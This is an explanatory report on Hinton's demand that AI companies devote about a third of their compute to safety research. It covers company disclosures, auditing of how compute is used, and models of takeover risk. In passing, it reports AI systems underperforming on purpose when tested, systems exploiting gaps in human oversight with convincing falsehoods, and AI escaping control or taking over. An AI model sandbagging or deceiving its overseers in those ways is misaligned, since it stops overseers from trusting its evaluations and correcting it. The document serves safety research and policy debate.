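# Geoffrey Hinton's call for AI companies to spend a third of their computing power on safety

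## What Hinton said, from 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. Since 2023 he has argued that the companies building those systems put far too little into making them safe. In the best-known version of his demand, companies would devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. He has also said repeatedly, usually without giving that figure, that governments should force companies to do more.

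Hinton did much of his work at the University of Toronto. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in images far better than its rivals. Google bought their start-up a year later (Deschamps, 2024, *Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton ‘flabbergasted’ after winning Nobel Prize*), and Hinton worked there for ten years. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

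Hinton left Google in spring 2023. At the time he told the New York Times that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to think about the effect on his employer, according to Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat than*. Two years later he told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, that he was 75, wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. He said that wanting to speak freely at an MIT Technology Review conference affected only the exact timing. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but he thought that anyone inside a big company ends up censoring himself.

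### Why the demand is about computing power

Compute is the industry's word for computing power, mostly specialised chips running over time, that companies use to train, study and run AI models. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and includes research on how to keep control of systems smarter than people. Capability research is meant to make AI systems more able.

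Much safety research consists of experiments on the models themselves, and these use a lot of compute. In October 2025, in another interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart that AI systems already "pretend to be dumber than they are" when people test them. To study this behavior, a researcher has to run a model many times under varied conditions. To find out whether a different training method removes it, the researcher has to train a model that way and run the tests again. A company that uses its chips for this work can't use them at the same time to train its next product or serve customers.

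How much a company would give up depends on what the third is taken from. Companies divide their compute between research and development (R&D compute) and running finished models for users (customer compute). If a company used 60 of every 100 chips for R&D and 40 for customers, a third of its R&D compute would be 20 chips. A third of all its compute would be about 33 chips, more than half of its R&D compute. A third of its research budget would be different again, because that budget also pays salaries. Hinton has variously referred to money, compute and "resources", and when he refers to compute he does not separate R&D compute from the rest.

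### From "comparable resources" to a third

Hinton's first version of the call did not include a number. On 5 May 2023, days after news of his departure from Google, he wrote on Twitter that AI had so much possible benefit that development should continue, but that people should also "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". He was explaining his position on an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and over a thousand others, that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. He proposed more safety research as an alternative to a pause. Daniel reports that Hinton had called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that China would not stop if the United States did.

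He did not say in the post who should provide these resources, or whether he meant money, people or chips. Resources literally comparable to those for development would be about half of the combined total, but a short post probably should not be read that precisely.

That October, Hinton co-signed a policy paper that named a fraction. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which had 24 signatories, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This is a minimum share of money, and it applies to governments as funders of research as well as to companies. Hinton's later remarks about compute apply only to companies.

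The paper's case for a third rests on the stakes and on a list of unsolved technical problems. More capable systems are better at exploiting gaps in human oversight, for instance by giving false but convincing answers. AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, nobody can yet interpret their inner workings well, and developers sometimes discover dangerous abilities only after training. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues thought some of these problems were unlikely to go away as models improved, so they needed direct work. They described a third as "comparable" to what companies and funders spend on capabilities, the word Hinton had used in May, though a third for safety leaves twice as much for everything else. They did not base the figure on an estimate of the resources needed to solve the listed problems.

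By June 2024 Hinton was arguing that companies should spend 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources on examining how AI might come to evade human control. He made the argument in a television interview, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. Further down, the same article puts the share at "roughly a third" of computational resources, for "safety testing". Both figures are the reporter's paraphrase. Hinton may have given a range that the reporter rounded up, or he may have used both numbers himself.

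Hinton gave even odds that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years. He thought it wise to do "lots of empirical experiments when it's slightly less smart than us", while people still had a chance of staying in control. This argument is about when companies use compute for safety as much as how much they use. A much weaker system may not show the behaviour that worries him, and it may be too late to experiment on a much stronger one. On this view, compute that companies promise for later is much less useful than compute they provide now.

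In the BNN Bloomberg interview, Hinton also doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside a third of their computing power. The big firms were in a race, he said, and if one pulled out the others would keep going. But if a rule bound all of them, "I'm not sure they would object", since it would be "equally difficult for all of them".

That works among firms under one government, but it is less clear what happens when the rivals are abroad. Hinton answered that countries would be forced to coordinate because none of them wants a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to take over. The following year he told Stewart that countries would not help one another make AI smarter but would share methods for stopping it from wanting power, and that he expected China and Europe to lead. But a compulsory third would need something closer to an agreement to limit how each country's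 companies use their chips, which is much harder than sharing methods.

### The Nobel Prize, 8 October 2024

Hinton used the attention from the prize to press for safety research, and that day he made two different requests for governments to compel companies to act.

The first came in a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize's website, when the interviewer asked Hinton what could allay people's fears about AI. He compared the problem with climate change, where he said everybody knows the solution is to stop burning carbon and only the political will is missing. He knew of no such solution for AI, so the first step was to find out what to do. In the transcript on the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* page, he says governments could force large firms to put "a lot more of their resources" into safety research, so that a company like OpenAI couldn't leave it "on the back burner".

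Later that day the University of Toronto held a virtual press conference. The university's *In his words* quotes him as saying that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety, and that "governments should force large companies to provide the computational facilities they need". Here he is asking specifically for chips for a group of researchers to use, but he did not say whether they would be company staff or academics. If he meant academics, a company could comply by opening part of its data centres to universities without changing its own research programme. The telephone version, by contrast, is about the company's own priorities.

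Neither text mentions a third or any other fraction, and neither do the news reports from that day. Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud his*, quotes Hinton's remark that "we urgently need more research" but leaves out the sentence about governments that followed it. BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* quotes him calling for "a serious effort to make sure it's safe", and Deschamps's wire report for the Canadian Press gives no figure either. The university published only selected quotations, so he could have mentioned a number that nobody wrote down. But on the published record, Hinton called for compulsion on the day of the prize and did not specify an amount.

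He left it open again in December, before and during the ceremonies in Stockholm. The University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to* describes him as urging companies to devote more funding to safety research, so the resource was again money. In an interview recorded on 6 December, the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he wanted "a lot of basic research now" on whether people can stay in control of things more intelligent than themselves. He argued that nobody knew what would happen, and that people were crazy to be certain either that all would be well or that AI would take over.

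### "Like a third", and after

The phrase that people now associate with Hinton, "like a third", comes from an interview with CBS in April 2025. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports his view that safety research should get about that share of the companies' computing power, far more than it gets now. Only those three words are a direct quotation. The reference to computing power and the comparison with the "much smaller fraction" that companies now allocate are in CBS's words. CBS asked the companies what that fraction was, and none of them would say. "Like a third" is a rough figure and should not be read as a threshold that Hinton had worked out, especially as he had apparently been content with 20 to 30 per cent ten months earlier.

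In the same article he put the risk of AI eventually taking control at 10 to 20 per cent. That June he told Bartlett that this estimate, which lies behind his demand, was "just gut", based on the thought that people still build these systems and are fairly ingenious.

In his long interview with Bartlett, Hinton said a good deal about safety spending but gave no fraction. He wanted governments to compel companies to put resources into safety, and said that companies were not doing much of this work "because you don't make profits that way". When Bartlett asked what ordinary people could do, Hinton could think only of pressing their governments to force companies to do this work. His closing message was that society should put "enormous resources" into finding out how to build AI that does not want to take over. In October, he spoke to Stewart of "huge effort".

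In these interviews Hinton also describes more clearly the research he wants. He separates the risk of people misusing AI from the risk of AI itself taking over, and talks mostly about the second. He does not expect anyone to restrain a superintelligence that wants to be rid of people, so he thinks research should aim at systems that never want to. His model is a mother and her baby, the one good case he knows of where the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. This research is much narrower than the "safety and ethical use" of the 2023 paper. A company could spend a third of its compute on safety in the broad sense, such as preventing fraud and offensive answers, and still do very little of what Hinton is asking for.

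He seems to think the narrow field gets hardly anything. Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him as saying that people should design AI systems to care about humans more than about themselves, and then complaining of "almost no resources". The remarks appear to come from his conversation on the Big Technology Podcast, which CEO Interviews has indexed. He also rejected the companies' argument that regulation is a brake. He compared it to a steering wheel and said the companies want to build a very fast car without one.

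### Which companies he blamed

Hinton has been gentler about Google, his former employer, than about other AI companies. Fortune (2023) quoted him in May of that year as saying that, for a company in a capitalist system, Google was "behaving as responsibly as you could expect", but he added that its legal duty was to its shareholders, which is different from serving everyone. A year later he told BNN Bloomberg that Google had been "very responsible" in holding back its early chatbots, while conceding that it "weren't doing that much work on safety". Google was protecting its reputation, and it joined the race once OpenAI had released a chatbot. His praise was for caution about releasing products and had little to do with research spending. By April 2025, according to CBS News, he was disappointed in Google for reversing its position on military uses of AI.

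He has been hardest on OpenAI. In June 2024 he described a split inside the company between people such as Sutskever, who wanted significant resources for safety, and people such as Sam Altman, its chief executive, who did not want to spend too much on it. At the Nobel press conference he said he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman, referring to Sutskever's part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. Asked to explain, he said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", as Hetzner reports. He was more careful with Bartlett in 2025. Asked whether Altman had a good moral compass, he replied "We'll see" and said he did not know Altman.

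Hinton also made his most specific charge about compute to Bartlett. He was "fairly sure" that OpenAI had indicated it would use a significant fraction of its compute for safety research and had then reduced that fraction, and he thought this was one of the reasons Sutskever left. He said he did not know the precise details and had "no inside information", because Sutskever does not discuss OpenAI with him when they have lunch. The same caution applies to his comparisons between what companies spend on safety and what they ought to spend, since he left Google in 2023 and does not cite a measurement of any company's safety compute in these interviews.

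On CNN on 28 December 2025 (date from Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*), Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether AI companies' chief executives took the risks seriously. Hinton replied that it depended on the company. He said that OpenAI was very concerned with the risks at first and had "progressively moved away from that", while Meta had always cared more about profit and less about safety (transcript in Sozai, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has*).

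In 2026 Hinton broadened his criticism. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he believed neither researchers nor technology companies give much thought to where AI is finally heading. In late May he told NBC News that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was losing its focus on safety too, as competition and financial pressure pushed it towards other goals. Two years earlier, he had described the same pressures to BNN Bloomberg when he explained why he did not expect any company to set aside a third of its compute unless all of them had to.

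## What companies have disclosed about their safety compute

Hinton complains that AI companies put far less than a third of their compute into safety, but until September 2026 little public information existed to check this claim. The public record consists mainly of an Anthropic estimate covering one week and an OpenAI pledge that the company did not keep, according to people familiar with the work.

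Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were among the companies that gave CBS News no figure for their safety compute in April 2025. All had said that safety was important and that they supported regulation in general, but they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers proposed.

A company spending anywhere near a third of its computing power on safety would have had a good reason to say so, but a company's silence does not prove that its share was small. It may not want rivals to know how it divides its chips. Some companies may not have known their own share, because there was no agreed rule about which jobs count as safety research.

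### Anthropic's 6 per cent

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety research. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes.

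Anthropic called its 6 per cent figure conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The figure excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. It therefore covers a fairly narrow kind of research, and a broader definition, which some researchers prefer, would give a higher number. IT之家 does not describe how Anthropic sorted individual jobs, which matters a lot when the share is this small. If Anthropic had counted jobs worth another 3 per cent of R&D compute as safety, the figure would have risen by half, to 9 per cent.

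Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. IT之家 reports it as the safety share of the R&D that AI itself carries out, which would mean that safety makes up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-led research than of its research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of all R&D compute that AI-driven research used, which would not be a measure of safety work. IT之家's account is more detailed, but both report the 6 per cent figure.

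A week in July is a short period to judge from. Companies train their largest models in runs that can occupy many chips for weeks. During a run, the safety share of compute falls even if safety researchers keep all their chips, and it rises again when the run ends. Growth in total compute can also lower the share. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, from Anthropic's accounts, that the company's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If R&D compute grew at that rate and safety researchers kept a fixed number of chips, their share would drop from 6 to 3 per cent in half a year. Anthropic also expected its numbers to change if companies agreed to slow frontier development together, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for.

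Anthropic also argued that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model does, so the share of compute is a poor measure of the overall effort. This is probably right about much of the work, since a researcher can learn a lot from a small model on a few chips. But a safety team that uses little compute may still need more, because managers may have turned down its requests, as people familiar with OpenAI's team say happened there.

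### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, led it with Jan Leike, who had run the company's existing alignment team. OpenAI promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" into the effort. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

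Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune within days, reported that the team never got the compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said its budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far below 20%. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

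By then, Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its allocation. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

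All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The news digest OODA Loop carried a similar account that month from a person on the team, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may be one of Kahn's sources, so this may not be separate confirmation. Leike's complaint is the firmest evidence of a shortage because he made it under his own name, though he gave no percentage.

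The only figure for what the team received is second-hand. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts it at 1 to 2 per cent of compute. The summary does not specify which total the percentage refers to or which months it covers.

Even an exact number might not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that last reading, a team that got 1 to 2 per cent in its first year was on schedule. The refused requests and the decision to disband the team with three years left are better evidence against OpenAI than the low share is.

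OpenAI later said that it continued to uphold the commitment, and Altman posted the same. That can be true only if the pledge covered safety work across the company, not just the Superalignment team. The original announcement gives this reading a little support, since it said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI made the pledge while introducing Superalignment, and most people took it to be for that team. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing how much compute its safety work has used since July 2023, but it does not appear to have done so.

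The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would have later. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute a year promises a fifth of that amount, 20 units, to safety in each of the next four years. If its compute triples yearly, it has 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700. Safety gets 80 of the 4,000 units, or 2 per cent, and its yearly share falls from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent even though the company keeps its promise. If the company had instead meant to spread the 20 units over the four years, at 5 units a year, safety would get half a per cent of the total.

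Tripling compute each year is realistic for OpenAI, whose compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's forecasts for 2027 imply somewhat slower growth, perhaps two and a half times a year. At that pace, a fixed amount of safety compute would still shrink quickly as a share of the total.

### Choosing the total

Anthropic's figure is a share of its R&D compute, while OpenAI's was a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. Hinton didn't specify what total his third refers to. Comparing the three figures makes little sense without first choosing a common total.

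Whether the share is taken from R&D compute or from all compute can matter more than the percentage. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for R&D and 60 for customers. Six per cent of its R&D compute is 2.4 units, and a third is 13.3 units. A third of all its compute is 33.3 units, or 83 per cent of the R&D budget, which would leave fewer than 7 units for capability research unless the company took chips away from customers.

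Anthropic seems to devote more of its compute to research than this imaginary company. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers account for no more than 27 to 38 per cent of its spending on compute. If everything else were R&D, the 6 per cent would come to roughly 4 per cent of all compute. This conversion is rough because some of the remainder goes to other internal uses, which would make the true figure lower, and because shares of spending don't exactly match shares of chips. With a split like Anthropic's, a third of all compute would take about half of the R&D compute, which is a very large change but less drastic than in the illustration.

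The one-third share can also be measured in money, and the amount depends on which spending is counted. Epoch AI, using figures from the news site The Information, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and its spending on training models at $4.1 billion. A third of total expenses would be about $3.2 billion, and a third of training spending about $1.4 billion. A third of the R&D budget, the measure used in the 2023 policy paper, would fall between the two.

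A company can raise the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety without doing any more safety research. If the company in the illustration moved 10 units from capability research to customers, its R&D total would drop to 30 and the same 2.4 units of safety compute would become 8 per cent. Moves like this are easy to make. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between serving customers, meeting its own internal needs, and researching and building new models. Measuring safety as a share of all compute avoids this problem, but that share falls whenever a product becomes popular, even if the company's research has not changed.

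Safety's share of R&D compute is probably the better guide to a company's research priorities, while its share of all compute is closer to what safety costs the business. If a company published the amounts of compute behind its percentages, readers could calculate both shares.

### What is missing

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any figure for safety compute, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one since its pledge. So nobody outside the companies can tell whether Anthropic's 6 per cent is high or low for the industry.

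Outside estimates are missing too, though some papers include hypothetical figures. Gan's economic model assumes a company that initially gives 5 per cent of all its compute to safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a format for companies to report their compute and include a sample report with illustrative numbers. It allocates 64 per cent of compute to capability R&D and 4 per cent to R&D that does little for capabilities. The second is about 6 per cent of the two combined, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

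Researchers can estimate a company's total compute from outside because data centres, power supplies and chip purchases leave public traces, but nothing public shows what each job is for. Counting published safety papers doesn't help much, since one paper may need a handful of chips and another several thousand.

### What an outsider would need

One reason Anthropic gave for tracking compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The amount of compute is easier to verify than its purpose. Gan points out that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs a finished one. But companies also run models for research, for example to test them, so outsiders can't easily distinguish R&D from serving customers, and it is even harder for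 them to distinguish safety research from capability research.

An outsider checking a claimed share would need to know the company's total compute, its rule for classifying the work and the period the figure covers, and would need access to the usage records. Under a method Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log every job in chip-hours, along with who ran it, the type of chip, and the code and data used. It would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, because a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one. The total should include idle chips, which account for 7 per cent in the sample report. Dean and Larsen also worry about research that a company does on compute outside its own accounts, which would make the total too small.

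The rule for separating safety work from capability work is the hardest part. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a rule that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and that still works when companies redescribe their projects to get round it. They accept that no rule will be exact, and would rather label harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. Dean and Larsen similarly count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic likewise left work with both effects out of its safety figure. Under rules like these, the reported safety share is best read as a minimum.

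Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. A few months of reports would show whether Anthropic's week in July was typical, and a fixed schedule would stop a company from picking a flattering week.

An outside auditor would then check the report against the logs. Dean and Larsen would also have the company describe perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capability work, picked at random with odds proportional to the compute each used. A large training run mislabelled as safety research would therefore very likely be picked. They want companies to publish where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial disclosures.

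They do not think the basic version of this scheme would be reliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they believe an auditor could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of a company's compute, the audit could easily distinguish a company that spends a third on safety from one that spends what Anthropic reports, but it could not reliably distinguish Anthropic's reported level from almost nothing.

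Even when a company gives outside evaluators access to its records, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

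Similar terms might work better for a safety share, because readers need only the percentage, the total, the rule and the auditor's view of the likely error. The job logs could stay confidential. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams', and to have the evaluators monitor measurements like these.

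## Arguments and models about the right share

Hinton wants more safety research because he thinks nobody knows how to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. He argues that researchers can learn most from experiments on systems slightly less able than people, that these experiments need a lot of compute, and that companies competing for profit won't provide enough of it unless governments step in.

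Hinton's claim about timing is open to some doubt, because a system too weak to escape control may behave well for that reason alone, and experiments on it could be falsely reassuring. But the claim holds as long as these experiments teach more than waiting would, which seems likely. His claim about profit is strongest for research on control, because few customers will pay for evidence about systems nobody has built yet, though they will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

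If Hinton is right on all of this, companies should devote much more computing power to safety than they do now. But his argument gives no reason to choose a third over a fifth or a half, all of which would be large increases on the 6 per cent of R&D compute that Anthropic reported. To choose a share, a regulator would need to know how much risk the next unit of safety compute removes, and what people lose when a company diverts that unit from other uses.

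### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Gan tries to estimate both. The model follows one company through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of the company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months, with 50 per cent going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

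Capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share of compute slows progress by about 30 per cent. Because total compute keeps growing, the company would finish only about four months late.

The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan writes the chance of this in any month, given that it hasn't happened yet, as:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

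Here F is the AI's capability. The term h(F) is the danger of operating a system at that level for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each further step up in capability. Slower progress means more months at each level, so it adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down all later danger. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

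Initially, half of the company's rate of safety learning comes from watching the models it has released, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it from 5 per cent to a third does so by about 80 per cent.

A regulator then picks the split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers can lose only a set share of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, 11.5 per cent in the main case. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

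The table shows the results when safety research gets a constant share of compute, capability research keeps its half, and all the extra compute for safety comes from what customers would have used. The losses and probabilities are Gan's, and the two highest shares follow from Gan's formula for lost services.

| Safety share of all compute | Value of services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
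| 5% | none | 75% |
| 15% | 11.5% | 58% |
| 31% | 34.5% | 41% |
| 46% | 69.1% | 31% |

Each additional percentage point of computing power devoted to safety reduces service to customers by more than the last and lowers risk by less. There is no threshold near a third, so the right share depends on how much service people would give up for a lower chance of catastrophe.

Varying the share over time works better. Under the 11.5 per cent limit, the best customer-funded schedule that Gan tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research. The share then falls in steps, returning to 5 per cent by the time the company is halfway to the final level of capability. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger at full speed is lower. Knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers lose less when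 compute is diverted early because models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

### Who gives up the compute

Taking the compute from customers reduces their services but does not delay advances in capability. Taking it from capability research delays each advance, which gives safety researchers longer to learn beforehand, but the company also operates dangerous systems for longer and customers wait for better models. In the main case, the extra learning time outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit of compute taken from capability research removes about 25 per cent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

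Taking safety compute from capability research can still cause the greater loss. Once the company reaches the final level, it no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of that compute immediately, they lose a lot with every month of delay, and Gan finds that the loss is smaller if safety compute comes from customers in the first place. If they can't use any of it, delay causes much less loss, and capability research should give up compute too. The break-even point is where customers receive 63.5 per cent of all compute after the company finishes.

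The better source of extra safety compute also depends on how much a company gives up. When customers may lose more than about 30 per cent of their services, further cuts hurt them so much that it is better to take the compute from capability research in either case. This also holds when a company starts with more than 64 per cent of its compute in capability research. Anthropic spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. However, the share it spent on capability research could be below 64 per cent.

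Few of the model's inputs are measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered those figures "for the sake of example" and guessed that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be, so the model starts from the assumption that safety research works fairly well. Gan also assumes the initial 50/5/45 split and a tenfold rise in the quality of service by the end.

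The assumption that danger stops when the takeoff period ends matters even more. In one test where the danger continued, a constant safety share within the same 11.5 per cent limit left the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions favour a larger share or a different source of compute, but its percentages are no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate them.

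### A quarter, by analogy with nuclear power

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) argued that AI companies should commit now to spending 25 per cent of their computing power on safety once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with the share rising after that. The index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. ptd based the 25 per cent figure on another dangerous technology. The strongest public model at the time of the AI attack that ptd uses for comparison scored 169.

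According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 per cent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and the 25 per cent is the midpoint of that range. The 205 comes from comparing damage. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion, while ptd puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, as ptd assumes, AI would reach Chernobyl's scale between 203 and 208 points. ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified.

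The nuclear figure is a poor guide to how much AI safety needs. Nuclear engineers design a plant to meet safety rules, and the share of its cost that goes to safety is a by-product. Those rules may also have been too strict. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) calls the US standard that radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable" the poster child of over-regulation. If critics of that standard are right, some of the 20 to 30 per cent bought little safety.

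A nuclear plant's safety budget mostly pays for equipment to guard against hazards that engineers understand, while safety compute would be used for research on a problem with no known solution. Nuclear developers also have far more time. Their projects often take ten to twenty years, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), whereas the whole takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months.

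Setting the trigger in advance is the better part of the proposal, because a company that thinks today's models are safe can still agree to spend more when later models reach 205. ptd thinks 25 per cent at that level is far too little, but that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stronger rules.

### Minimum shares and caps

The AI Futures Project goes much further, suggesting that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and either use at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish or donate that share to safety nonprofits. This would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. The group is confident that such limits would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. Until then, it wants companies to try out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent.

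This quarter is a share of all compute, so it is not necessarily smaller than Hinton's third. If customers use 70 per cent of compute, safety research would take 25 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or 83 per cent of R&D compute.

Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group in November 2026, set a ceiling on capability research instead of a minimum for safety. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of all compute, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. R&D that does little for capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent, and programs that screen for misuse also get 11 per cent. The 11 per cent for R&D is far below a third of all compute but slightly more than a third of R&D compute. A company could therefore meet one version of Hinton's demand while using about a ninth of its compute for safety research, or less if some of this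 R&D is ordinary product work.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Enforcing any such rule requires knowing how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so audited reports should come first.

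One worry about these plans is that they would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But Forethought warns in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that chips built up during an agreed pause would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed. A company could likewise move chips it had set aside for safety back to capability research.

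Researchers also disagree about when restraint matters most. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late, when the risk is greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. It considers a constant share second best because most of the time gained comes when AI is less capable. Gan instead puts most of the safety compute early, but Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge however good the AI is. Putting more of the compute later would work better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the takeoff period. That doesn't seem far-fetched, since Gan assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as fast.

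### Objections to a fixed share

Much safety research also makes models more capable. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to have both effects, so it proposes that companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. This is a good incentive, but companies might keep their best code out of the published experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real systems. The group would therefore allow some redactions. It would also start at 5 per cent of compute, a share small enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

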